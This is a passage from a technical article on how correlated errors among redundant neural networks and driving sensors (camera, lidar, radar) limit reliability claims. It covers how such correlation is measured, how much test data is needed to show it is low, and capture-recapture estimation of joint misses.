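3. The program adds a penalty of −ln(1 − q). If B gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If B gives it 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1.
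4. The program does the same with the roles reversed.
5. It multiplies the average penalty by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary training loss, which is low when a network gives the right answer a high probability.

Without the penalty, a pair of letter networks scored about 93.5%. With λ around 7.5, ρ fell to about 0.5 and the pair's score rose by almost one percentage point, although each network alone became slightly less accurate. The paper describes this score in one place as the accuracy after adding both networks' probabilities, and in another as the share of letters that at least one network gets right. The numbers fit the second description, because networks with ρ = 0.71 both fail on 6.5% of letters. If that description is correct, this light penalty removed about one in seven joint failures.

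A heavy penalty (λ = 200) lowered ρ below 0.3 but also reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Two networks with that accuracy and correlation would both fail on up to 14% of letters, about twice as many as without the penalty.

If A reads a u as a v, B can avoid the penalty by reading it as an n, but both networks are still wrong. A detector that chooses only between "person" and "no person" has just one possible wrong answer for each input, so the penalty amounts to giving B extra training on the examples that A gets wrong.

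With five letter networks, the effect depended on the voting rule.

| Training | Mean ρ | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, no penalty | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |

The first row is the group described earlier, whose five networks had no special training and all failed together on only 4% of letters. Five independent networks would all fail on about six letters in a million. The moderate penalty gains one more point if the group fails only when all five networks fail, but loses two under a majority vote. A low ρ is a poor target for training. At λ = 100, the program kept the correlation down largely by ruining some of the networks. Another penalty, aimed directly at ρ, made ρ negative but improved the group less than the first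 penalty did.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the modest gain may not carry over to larger ones. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) examined nearly 600 groups of classification networks. Methods that give up some accuracy for more diversity helped groups of small networks but harmed groups of large ones. Using larger networks helped much more than mixing architectures or training methods, even though the larger networks often disagreed less.

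### Five views of the same digit

Different sensors should lower the correlation more, because each receives different information. Gottschalk and colleagues simulated this with 3D-MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits converted to 3D point clouds. They rotated each digit by five angles, flattened each view into a 2D image and trained one network per view.

The mean error correlation was only about 0.25. The single networks were right on 70% to 82% of digits, and at least one of the five was right on 97%. All five failed on the remaining 3%, whereas independent networks with the same accuracies would all have failed on about 0.1%. A majority vote scored 82%, no better than the best single network. The training penalty brought no further gain.

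These views are a weak model of a camera and a lidar, whose errors could be more or less correlated than in this test. They could be more correlated because a parked van can block the view of every sensor on a car, whereas each flattened picture loses a different part of the digit's shape, so many errors have a cause that affects only one view. They could be less correlated because a camera and a lidar measure different physical quantities, while all five pictures come from the same points. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that even a correlation as low as the lowest in these experiments would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

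### N-version machine learning

Fumio Machida's group, the Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has applied N-version programming to neural networks since 2019. Its web page *N-version Machine Learning System* lists three ways to build a pair: two models with the same input, one model with two inputs, or two models, each with its own input. The best choice depends on how the errors coincide, so the group counts the errors that occur together.

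Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compares several models on 10,000 handwritten digits. Two are not neural networks: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between classes. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| First model (109 errors) paired with | Errors of the second | Joint errors | Expected if independent | ρ |
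|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger convolutional network | 89 | 46 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| A network without convolutional layers | 155 | 56 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| A random forest | 293 | 82 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| A support vector machine | 296 | 73 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| The same network, given rotated digits | 691 | 76 | 7.5 | 0.26 |

Replacing the second neural network with a different learning method barely changed the error correlation ρ. All the models had learned from the same 60,000 digits, and ambiguous digits are hard to classify with a decision tree too.

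Machida also worked out when a majority vote of three models beats the best one. The vote corrects the best model when only that model is wrong, and overrules it when only the other two are wrong, so voting helps only if the first case is more common. For the convolutional network, the random forest and the support vector machine, the vote corrected 20 of the best model's errors but overruled 104 of its correct answers, so errors rose from 109 to 193. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have made about 15 errors. The three neural networks did better, but their vote made 90 errors, compared with 89 for the best network alone. All three were wrong on only 29 digits, so a rule that needed only one correct network would have cut failures by two thirds.

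The same thing happened with traffic signs. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three well-known networks and tested them on about 6,300 images of German signs. The best network classified 98.13% correctly, and a majority vote 97.88%. The paper doesn't report error correlation, but a majority vote can fail only when at least two networks are wrong, so two or more must have been wrong on at least about 134 images. If their errors had been independent, that number would have been about 19.

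A better voting rule recovered some of the loss. Gao and colleagues added up the networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks that made fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. Accuracy rose to 98.40%, and dangerous mistakes fell to 11, from 17 with the best single network. This useful gain came from using the networks' confidence, and their errors were as correlated as before.

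Nagao and Machida compared all 21 pairs of seven object detectors in their driving simulator, again counting errors among real objects and ghosts together. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two fast detectors from the YOLO family, were both wrong on 14.5% of items, and at least one was wrong on 23.2%. If the two are about equally accurate, this implies a ρ of roughly 0.7. FCOS and SSD, which have less similar designs, were both wrong on only 7.1%, and at least one was wrong on 32.2%, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.2 under the same assumption. So architecture mattered much more here than in the letter experiment.

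Ghosts, detections of pedestrians who do not exist, may exaggerate the difference. If FCOS reports one and SSD does not, the item counts as an error for FCOS and a success for SSD. Therefore, a network looks diverse if it produces many ghosts that its partner does not, even if both miss the same real pedestrians. Assessing the networks for braking requires a separate count of misses.

Nagao and Machida also tested one network on pictures from five cameras mounted side by side, up to 60 centimetres from the centre. It was wrong in all five views on 9.7% of items. The five different networks described earlier, which shared the central camera, were all wrong on 4.4%. But the scoring used the objects visible from the central camera, which put the other four cameras at a disadvantage, so the comparison does not show whether extra cameras or extra networks help more.

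### Camera, lidar and radar on real roads

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* compares camera and lidar, and provides the best available measurement for real sensors. Its main analysis covers 187,544 labelled road objects in nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. The researchers did not calculate ρ, but it can be calculated from the shares they published.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | ρ |
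|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The errors of these two detectors are less correlated than those of two similar networks on one camera, but they are clearly not independent. The correlation rises with distance, as objects cover fewer pixels and return fewer laser points. Close to the car, a system that reacts when either detector reports an object would miss a third as many objects as the lidar detector alone.

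The correlation also varies with the type of object. It is about 0.49 for cars and 0.31 for pedestrians. Even so, 37% of pedestrians are missed by both detectors, compared with 23% of cars, because each detector misses a larger share of pedestrians.

The miss rates are high partly because the test is strict. A detection counts only if its outline, seen from above, overlaps sufficiently with the true one. If a camera detector sees a pedestrian but places them a metre too far away, that can count as a miss, although a car could still brake in time. Many of these misses would not matter on the road, and those that would matter may be correlated to a different degree. The analysis also does not cover ghosts (detections of objects that are not there) or separate results in rain or darkness from those in good conditions.

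The value of 0.16 is also of little use for estimating rare failures. With miss rates above 15%, it makes joint misses 1.8 times as frequent as they would be if the detectors missed independently. If ρ stayed at 0.16 while each detector improved to one miss in 100,000, joint misses would be about 16,000 times as frequent as under independence. Whether ρ would rise or fall as the detectors improved is unknown.

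Evidence on radar is thinner. *TransCAR* (2023), which proposes a way to combine cameras and radar, counted the objects that each sensor missed in the nuScenes training data. Radar missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, mainly because it covered a narrow vertical angle and its wide beams resolve small objects poorly. These figures cover radar alone, so they don't show how its errors correlate with those of another sensor. Even if the errors were fully independent, this radar would catch only 22% of the pedestrians that another channel missed. *TransCAR* nevertheless found that adding radar clearly improved detection by camera.

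Recorded datasets also contain few of the faults that develop in service. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies such faults and describes independence as a reasonable assumption for some of them, such as low sun that blinds the camera but not the radar. The assumption is less reasonable for software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it, or for bad weather acting on a worn or misaligned sensor. The paper gives no figures for error correlation, but it identifies causes that a test on clean recordings would leave out.

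### Images that defeat every network

Some inputs are so difficult or ambiguous that changing the network hardly helps. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five network designs to diagnose skin lesions from close-up photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how many to expect by chance, they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times and found no more than about three shared failures.

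They then showed 190 of the difficult images, and 80 that every network had classified correctly, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience each. The doctors' agreement with the dataset's labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for the easy images and 0.08 for the difficult ones. The five networks had all been trained first on the same general image collection and then on the same photographs, so shared training probably explains some of the failures. But some of the pictures were blurred, and where experts cannot identify the lesion either, a sixth network is unlikely to help, though a sharper photograph might.

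Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, found the same pattern in an aerial image of farmland that records 204 bands of light for each pixel. They trained ten kinds of model, from a random forest to recent neural networks, to identify the crop or ground cover, and kept the training and test areas apart. All ten misclassified 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels in every one of five runs. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that all ten misclassified confused the same two classes. Faghih and colleagues conclude that these classes look too similar in the recorded light for any of the models to separate them.

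### Do better networks make more similar errors?

In the farmland study, the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.47 across all ten models and 0.54 among the four most accurate. This fits the theory of shared difficulty if better models mainly eliminate the easier errors, leaving those that most models make.

Much of the other evidence comes from language models, including the finding mentioned earlier by Goel and colleagues in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models both answered wrongly. The models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, about twice the chance level or more. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, as did models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

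Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested judgements of whether statements are true, and found that pairs from different families shared almost as many errors as pairs from the same family, with a difference of less than one percentage point. Both results may not apply to perception, because language models learn from largely overlapping text, while two carmakers may have quite different recordings.

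Improving one channel can reduce joint failures and make the car safer, even if its errors become more like the other channel's. In the nuScenes study, the researchers kept the lidar detector fixed and tried three camera detectors of increasing quality. The weakest found 13% of the pedestrians that the lidar detector missed, the next 19% and the best 27%. ρ may have risen or fallen as the camera detector improved, but there were fewer pedestrians that neither detector found.

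### What the measures hide

Researchers describe shared errors with several different measures, so their figures are often not comparable.

| Measure | What it describes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation ρ | How closely two networks' failures coincide | Its maximum is below 1 if one network fails more often |
| Dependence factor c | Joint failures relative to independence | It is small when failures are common, even if they coincide closely |
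| Error coverage | Share of inputs that at least one network gets right | It can be high simply because one network is very good |
| Error consistency κ | Agreement, beyond chance, on which inputs are right or wrong | It has the same limit as ρ, and treats all wrong answers alike |
| Misclassification agreement | Among joint errors, agreement beyond chance on the wrong answer | It does not show how often joint errors happen |

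The first two measures can rank pairs of networks in opposite orders. The letter networks have a ρ of 0.71 and a c of about 8. Machida's two convolutional networks have a lower ρ, 0.46, but a higher c, about 47, because their errors are ten times rarer.

Researchers who compare neural networks with human vision prefer error consistency. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains, simple agreement mostly reflects accuracy: two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of images. Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

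κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ equals ρ when both networks are equally accurate, and is closer to zero than ρ when they are not. κ can also be misleading when one network is nearly perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a network approaches 100% accuracy, its error consistency with people must approach zero, whichever errors it still makes.

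On Machida's digits, choosing the redundant partner with the lower ρ would leave more of the original network's errors uncorrected. The rotated copy has a ρ of 0.26 with the original and corrects 33 of its 109 errors, while the larger network has a ρ of 0.46 and corrects 63. The rotated copy makes so many errors of its own that its ρ could not exceed 0.39 even if it corrected none of the original's errors.

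One remedy is to divide the overlap by the largest value that the two error rates allow, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* does. The rotated copy shares 76 of a possible 109 errors, or 70%, and the larger network shares 46 of a possible 89, or 52%. This measure correctly ranks the rotated copy above the larger network. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to rescale κ in a similar way.

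None of these corrections accounts for which wrong answer the networks give. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses misclassification agreement to do so. Which wrong answer they give doesn't matter for a pedestrian alarm, since two channels that miss a person fail to raise it whether both detect a post or one detects a shadow. It matters a great deal in a vote on traffic signs. Two networks that both read 30 as 80 outvote the third, but if they give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that there is an error.

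A developer can avoid most of these problems by publishing four counts for a pair of channels: both right, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, and both wrong. Anyone can then calculate ρ, c, κ or coverage from them. The counts should be separate for misses and ghosts, and for conditions such as distance and weather, because the nuScenes average of 0.40 combines values ranging from 0.16 to 0.51.

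## How much test data it takes to show low correlation

To claim that redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed, a developer must first show that a camera channel and a lidar channel share far fewer errors than the networks measured so far. Showing this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### How low the correlation has to be

Two equally reliable channels fail together with a probability of about p² + ρp, but the product rule includes only the first term. The rule stays roughly right as long as the second term is no larger than the first, which means ρ must not exceed p. Since the product rule sets p at √p_tol, ρ must not exceed √p_tol.

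At this limit the dependence factor c is 2. If c stays at 2, each channel's test must be √2 times as long, or 41% longer, and nearly all of the saving remains.

For a system target of one failure in a million trials, the correlation ρ between channel failures can be at most about 0.001. Under the low estimate for German traffic, each channel is allowed to fail once in 71,000 km, and the correlation, counted per kilometre, can then be at most about 1.4×10⁻⁵.

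### The derivation with Fisher's transformation

A correlation measured in a test differs from the true one by chance. To calculate how long the test must be, Gottschalk and colleagues use a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced:

Z = ½ ln((1 + ρ̂)/(1 − ρ̂))

Here ρ̂ is the correlation measured over N trials. In large samples, Z is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). The derivation then takes four steps:

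1. Assume the best case, in which the true correlation and the measured one are both zero.
2. The confidence interval for Z then reaches z/√(N − 3) to either side of zero, where z is the quantile of the normal distribution for the chosen confidence level.
3. Close to zero, Z and ρ are almost equal, so the same interval applies to ρ.
4. The upper end of the interval must not exceed √p_tol. Squaring both sides and ignoring the 3 gives

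N ≥ z² / p_tol

Redundancy reduces the testing needed for each channel, because the tolerable failure rate rises from p_tol to its much larger square root. But the number of trials needed to measure a correlation grows with the square of the required precision, which cancels that reduction.

Gottschalk and colleagues set z² at 2.706 for 95% confidence and 13.831 for 99.99%. These are squares of one-sided quantiles, but their formula describes a two-sided interval, for which z² would be 3.84 and 15.1. The one-sided values are easy to defend because the developer only has to rule out a correlation that is too high. Both pairs are close to the factors of 3.0 and 9.2 in the zero-failure rule. In the low German estimate, showing at 95% confidence that ρ is low enough would take 13.5 billion km with the one-sided value and 19.2 billion km with the two-sided one, while testing the whole system would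 take 15 billion km.

Like the zero-failure rule, the formula gives only a minimum. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh and Hutson, 2021) examines tests for showing that a correlation is negligible. If "negligible" means between −0.1 and 0.1, the usual test at the 5% level cannot succeed with fewer than 272 pairs of observations, which agrees with 2.706/ρ². With 272 pairs, it succeeds only if the measured correlation is almost exactly zero. An 80% chance of success takes about 850 pairs if the true correlation is zero, and about 2,450 if it is 0.05. By the same reasoning, a developer whose channels are independent should plan for about 8.5/p_tol trials.

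### The same result by counting failures

Counting failures gives the same total without any theory of correlation. Let r be the chance that the second channel fails in a trial where the first fails. To put a limit on r, the tester collects failures of the first channel and checks whether the second also failed each time. By the zero-failure rule, the tester needs about 3/r failures of the first channel, and the second must have worked in all of them.

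The first channel fails once in 1/p trials on average, so collecting 3/r failures takes 3/(r·p) trials. The joint failure probability, r·p, must not exceed p_tol, so the test needs 3/p_tol trials, the same number as a direct test of the system.

The test takes just as long with a better first channel. If the channel fails a tenth as often, r can be ten times higher, so the tester needs only a tenth as many failures, but each failure takes ten times as long to appear.

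In the low German estimate, the tester would have to collect about 212,000 failures of the first channel, none of them shared by the second. At one failure every 71,000 km, this takes 15 billion km. Proving a single channel's failure rate takes only 261,000 km, but a channel that passes has no failures in that distance, so the test provides no information about overlap. *smartcor* (2026), which is about choosing correlation measures, notes that the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is undefined if either of them never changes.

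Developers can test a camera channel and a lidar channel on different recordings, but they can count joint failures only if both sensors recorded the same scenes. Labellers also have to check the frames on which the channels agree, because both channels may have missed the same pedestrian.

### Why separate tests need an added assumption

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the general argument at NASA in 1993. They considered three versions of a program that take a majority vote. The vote fails if at least two versions fail, which happens with probability

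P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2·P(all fail)

None of the three pair probabilities can be larger than the system's total failure probability. If the system may fail at most once in a billion runs, the same limit applies to each pair failing together. The formula also doesn't multiply the pair probabilities by another small number, so they have to be estimated precisely, and that takes as much testing as the system itself.

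Testing each version separately leaves the system's probability of failure almost completely unknown. In one example, each of three versions fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per run and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails within an hour with a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the same three test results are consistent with any probability from zero to about 10⁻².

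An assumption can close this gap if it lets engineers calculate the joint failure rate from something they can measure quickly. Independence is the simplest such assumption. Butler and Finelli doubt that anyone could verify a more realistic one for very reliable systems, because it would have to hold at failure rates too low to observe. They also see no hope of deriving one from theory, since programming errors come from human reasoning. Perception engineers are slightly better off because they can use physics to describe how rain weakens a laser pulse, though not what a network failed to learn.

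*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relies on an assumption of this kind, an upper limit on the dependence factor c. Its target is to keep c·p² below about one joint miss in six billion hours for each pair of channels. If c is higher, the channels need a lower p to meet the same limit. Verifying that limit for one pair would take about 18 billion hours of testing without a joint miss.

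### Where the normal approximation fails

Fisher's method and the count agree when ρ has to be as low as p, but they can differ greatly for weaker claims. The table compares them at 95% confidence for two channels that each fail on one frame in a thousand. The last column gives the chance that independent channels complete the counting test without a joint failure.

| Claim | Joint failures per million frames at the limit | Frames by Fisher's method | Frames by counting | Chance that independent channels pass |
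|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ is at most 0.1 | 101 | 271 | 30,000 | 97% |
| ρ is at most 0.01 | 11 | 27,000 | 270,000 | 76% |
| ρ is at most 0.001 | 2 | 2.7 million | 1.5 million | 22% |

The first row shows that something is wrong with Fisher's method here. In 271 frames, each channel will probably not fail even once.

The second row is more dangerous because 27,000 frames, with about 27 failures per channel, look like a serious test. If ρ is exactly 0.01, the expected number of joint failures is only 0.3, so about 74% of such tests contain none. When that happens, the measured correlation is about −0.001, Fisher's method puts the upper limit at 0.009, and the tester concludes with 95% confidence that ρ is below 0.01. A pair with ρ = 0.01 should pass at most 5% of the time, but it passes about three tests out of four. With no joint failures in 27,000 frames, counting supports only an upper limit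 of 0.11 on ρ.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves that, for two equally accurate classifiers, error consistency (which then equals ρ) is the share of results that one would copy from the other if it otherwise acted independently. A channel with a ρ of 0.01 would copy 270 of the 27,000 results. Nearly all of these would be successes, which cannot be distinguished from independent ones.

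Fisher's method assumes that the measured correlation varies smoothly around the true value. With so few joint failures, it jumps from −0.001 with no joint failures to 0.036 with one and 0.073 with two. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) notes that the method works well for normally distributed data but causes problems for other data. *A family of divergence-based correlation measures for contingency tables under bivariate normality* (2026) found in simulations that similar intervals became unreliable when the table of counts was sparse.

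Fisher's variance is also too small here. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, derive the correct large-sample variance for yes-or-no data. For rare failures it is about c/N, whereas Fisher's is about 1/N. The two agree if the channels are independent, but a test has to guard against correlated channels, and at a ρ of 0.01, c is 11. Multiplying the 27,000 frames by 11 gives about 300,000, close to the result of the count.

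At a ρ of 0.001, c is only 2, and Fisher's method is much less inaccurate. With 2.7 million frames, a pair at the limit would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The counting test in the last row needs fewer frames, but most independent pairs would fail it. To give them an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 9.7 million frames and can allow up to 12 joint failures.

At the lower price in the German estimate, labelling 9.7 million frames would cost about €7.5 million, which a carmaker could afford. But with one frame every 10 metres, the result would only show that the pair fails together less than once in 5,000 km. These figures also assume that each frame is an independent trial, but the persistent errors that Berk and colleagues describe would make a real test several times longer.

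A narrow confidence interval for ρ can also mislead when the two events have very different frequencies. Pohle and colleagues use records of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The correlation between vaccination and survival is only 0.23, with a 90% interval from 0.16 to 0.30. Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value the two frequencies allow, is 0.83, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.96. For the same 357 patients, the measure with the narrower interval makes the link look much weaker. When two channels have unequal failure rates, it is safer to set the limit on the joint failure probability than on ρ.

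### Resampling does not solve the problem

Researchers who compare neural networks with human vision have recently faced a milder form of the same difficulty. They usually reported error consistency as a single number. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws trials at random from the test results, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the error consistency. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

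The intervals were wide. In a simulation with a true value of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. When the researchers re-analysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They still found that people resemble each other more than models resemble people, and the overall order of the models stayed much the same. But they could not tell from the data which of two closely ranked models resembled people more.

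They advise using at least 1,000 trials and a task on which accuracy is around 75%, and never above 90%. This suits a laboratory, where the experimenter can blur the images until people make enough mistakes. A safety channel has to be right far more often than that on the road, and if testers made its task artificially hard, they would measure a different set of errors.

At very high accuracy, bootstrapping also underestimates error consistency, which is dangerous because it makes the networks' errors look less correlated than they are. This happens because some resampled sets contain no errors by one of the networks, and error consistency is then zero whatever the other network does. The problem is worst when the original test contains no joint failures, because no resampled set can then contain one either. The upper end of the confidence interval is then at or below zero, however short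 the test was.

### A test that finds no correlation

The usual significance test for two channels assumes they are independent and rejects that hypothesis if the data contradict it strongly enough. Such a test rejected independence for all the pairs of letter and picture networks, and this was solid evidence because those small networks make thousands of errors.

A finding of no correlation would have meant much less. Suppose two channels each fail once in a thousand frames and have a ρ of 0.1, so that they fail together about 100 times as often as independent channels would. A test with 10,000 frames contains one joint failure on average, and more than a third of such tests contain none. With no joint failures, the significance test finds no correlation, and a careless analyst would report that the channels are independent. A developer could make this outcome more likely by testing less.

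Shieh and Hutson say that researchers who study people often mistake a non-significant result for proof that an effect is absent. The remedy is an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. The tester assumes that ρ is at least as high as the limit and has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. If the test is too short, the developer can't claim low correlation, which is appropriate in a safety argument.

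Butler and Finelli show that even a very long test can miss correlated failures. Suppose each program version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a ρ of about 0.01. A 100-year test would most likely contain no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate that a majority vote of three versions fails about three times in ten billion hours, but the real rate would be over 300 times higher. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for systems that fail fairly often, but can never confirm it for extremely reliable ones.

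### New places and new software

Even a successful test shows low correlation for only one pair of channels under one mix of conditions. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on weakly correlated channels when conditions change with time and location.

The joint failure rate can change far more than the failure rates of the individual channels. Suppose two channels each fail in one frame out of a thousand in clear weather and in one out of twenty in snow, and that their failures are independent within each kind of weather. In a region without snow, ρ is zero and both channels fail together in one frame out of a million. If the carmaker sells the car in a region where it snows 1% of the time, each channel fails about 50% more often, which might seem acceptable. But joint failures become 26 times as frequent, and ρ rises to 0.016. Tests in the first region could not have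 revealed this increase because they included no snow.

Updating the software in either channel creates a new pair, so evidence of low correlation from the old pair may no longer apply. If each team releases four versions a year at different times, the pair changes eight times a year. Testing the new pair on old recordings helps only if they contain enough failures to reveal an overlap, and the new version may fail on different scenes than the old one did.

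Carrying a result over from one pair to another that seems similar is also risky. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, ten people did the same visual task, and the error consistency between pairs of them ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Two versions of one network probably differ less than two people do, but even a small change in correlation could make a claim that ρ is below 10⁻⁵ false.

Manufacturers can keep checking after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the international standard ISO 21448 requires them to monitor cars in use, for example to see whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. A car can easily record when its channels disagree, but if both miss the same pedestrian, there is no disagreement to record, and the manufacturer may learn of the joint failure only if there is a crash.

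## Estimating joint failures with fewer labelled frames

Directly proving a low joint failure rate takes billions of labelled frames, so researchers have looked for ways to use unlabelled or partly labelled recordings. The obvious first step is to compare the channels with each other. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) proposes a monitor that checks the outputs of redundant perception components for consistency. Such a comparison reveals disagreements but cannot detect hazards that both channels miss.

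Test drivers don't close this gap. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that they can flag ghosts fairly easily because the car often stops or swerves for them. But missing an object on the pavement usually has no visible effect.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Quality engineers use the same method with two inspectors who search for defects, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes. With two detectors A and B, the estimate is

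joint misses ≈ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

The formula is correct if the detectors miss objects independently. The table applies it to 1,000 objects, of which each detector finds 900.

| | Independent misses | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 810 | 864 |
| Found only by A | 90 | 36 |
| Found only by B | 90 | 36 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 64 |
| **Estimated joint misses** | **10** | **1.5** |

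Correlation raises the true number of joint misses but lowers the estimate, because correlated detectors disagree less often. If both detectors missed exactly the same 100 objects, the estimate would be zero. Comparing the detectors with each other also overstates each one's detection rate. At ρ = 0.6, A finds 96% of the objects that B finds, but only 90% of all objects.

The nuScenes recordings allow a check on real roads, because people labelled the objects that both the camera and lidar detectors missed. The estimates below come from applying the formula to the published shares.

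| Distance | Missed by both, according to the labels | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 5.6% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 6.9% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 3.7% |
| All objects | 31.2% | 5.1% |

Overall, the estimate is too low by a factor of six. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes a remedy that assumes independence only among objects with the same measured features. Grouping objects by distance is a mild form of this remedy, but the estimate is still too low in every distance group, and beyond 50 metres it is too low by a factor of 16. Without labels, ghosts would also distort the estimate, because the formula would count each one as a real object that only one detector found.

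Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count cases of a disease from several registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers, so a case missing from one is likely to be missing from the rest. It recommends using at least three sources. A third detector reveals some of the dependence between the other two, but the estimate then requires assuming that the dependence between any two detectors is equally strong whether or not the third finds the object.

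If that assumption fails, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose three detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 objects. If the misses follow the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.6, all three miss about 50 objects, but the three-detector formula gives 250. Suppose instead that 60 objects are invisible to every detector and the remaining objects are missed independently. All three then miss at least 60 objects, but the formula gives fewer than one, and the objects found by at least one detector show no sign of dependence.

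Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* why more data of this kind cannot show which estimate is right. Every such estimate needs an assumption that links the observed cases to the unobserved ones. The data cannot test that assumption, because two models can fit the observations equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. The paper concludes that researchers who cannot justify an assumption should not publish an estimate. For perception, the justification has to come from outside the comparison, for example from labels on a sample of the frames.

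### Sensor reliability without ground truth

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, developed a fuller model that also allows for ghosts. An overview in German, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), explains how it works. The model covers a limited area around the car. At any moment the area either contains an object or is empty, and the model treats this as unknown. Each of n sensors reports either an object or nothing, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of reports. The probability of each pattern is

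P(pattern) = p_obj · P(pattern if there is an object) + (1 − p_obj) · P(pattern if the area is empty)

where p_obj is the share of the time that the area contains an object. The other two probabilities depend on how often each sensor detects real objects, how often it reports ghosts and how strongly the sensors' errors depend on each other. Bayesian inference then estimates all these values from the frequency of each pattern.

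A few sensors provide few frequencies from which to estimate the model. Three sensors produce eight patterns, but only seven of the patterns' shares are independent because they add up to one. Even without any dependence between sensors, the model has seven unknowns: p_obj, three detection probabilities and three ghost probabilities. Five sensors provide 31 independent shares for 11 unknowns. But if every pair of sensors has its own dependence for misses and another for ghosts, the number of unknowns also rises to 31, leaving no data to check the model.

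In tests with synthetic data, the method found the correct reliabilities as long as the assumed form of dependence was adequate. Berk and colleagues say the main challenge is checking that assumption without ground truth.

Two later studies used real recordings. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) found that the estimates for five sensors were of the same order of magnitude as ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, also got close estimates from Waymo's public dataset, but these were not robust to changes in the parameters. Estimates this accurate could help a developer spot a poor sensor in a large fleet, but they are too coarse for a safety target.

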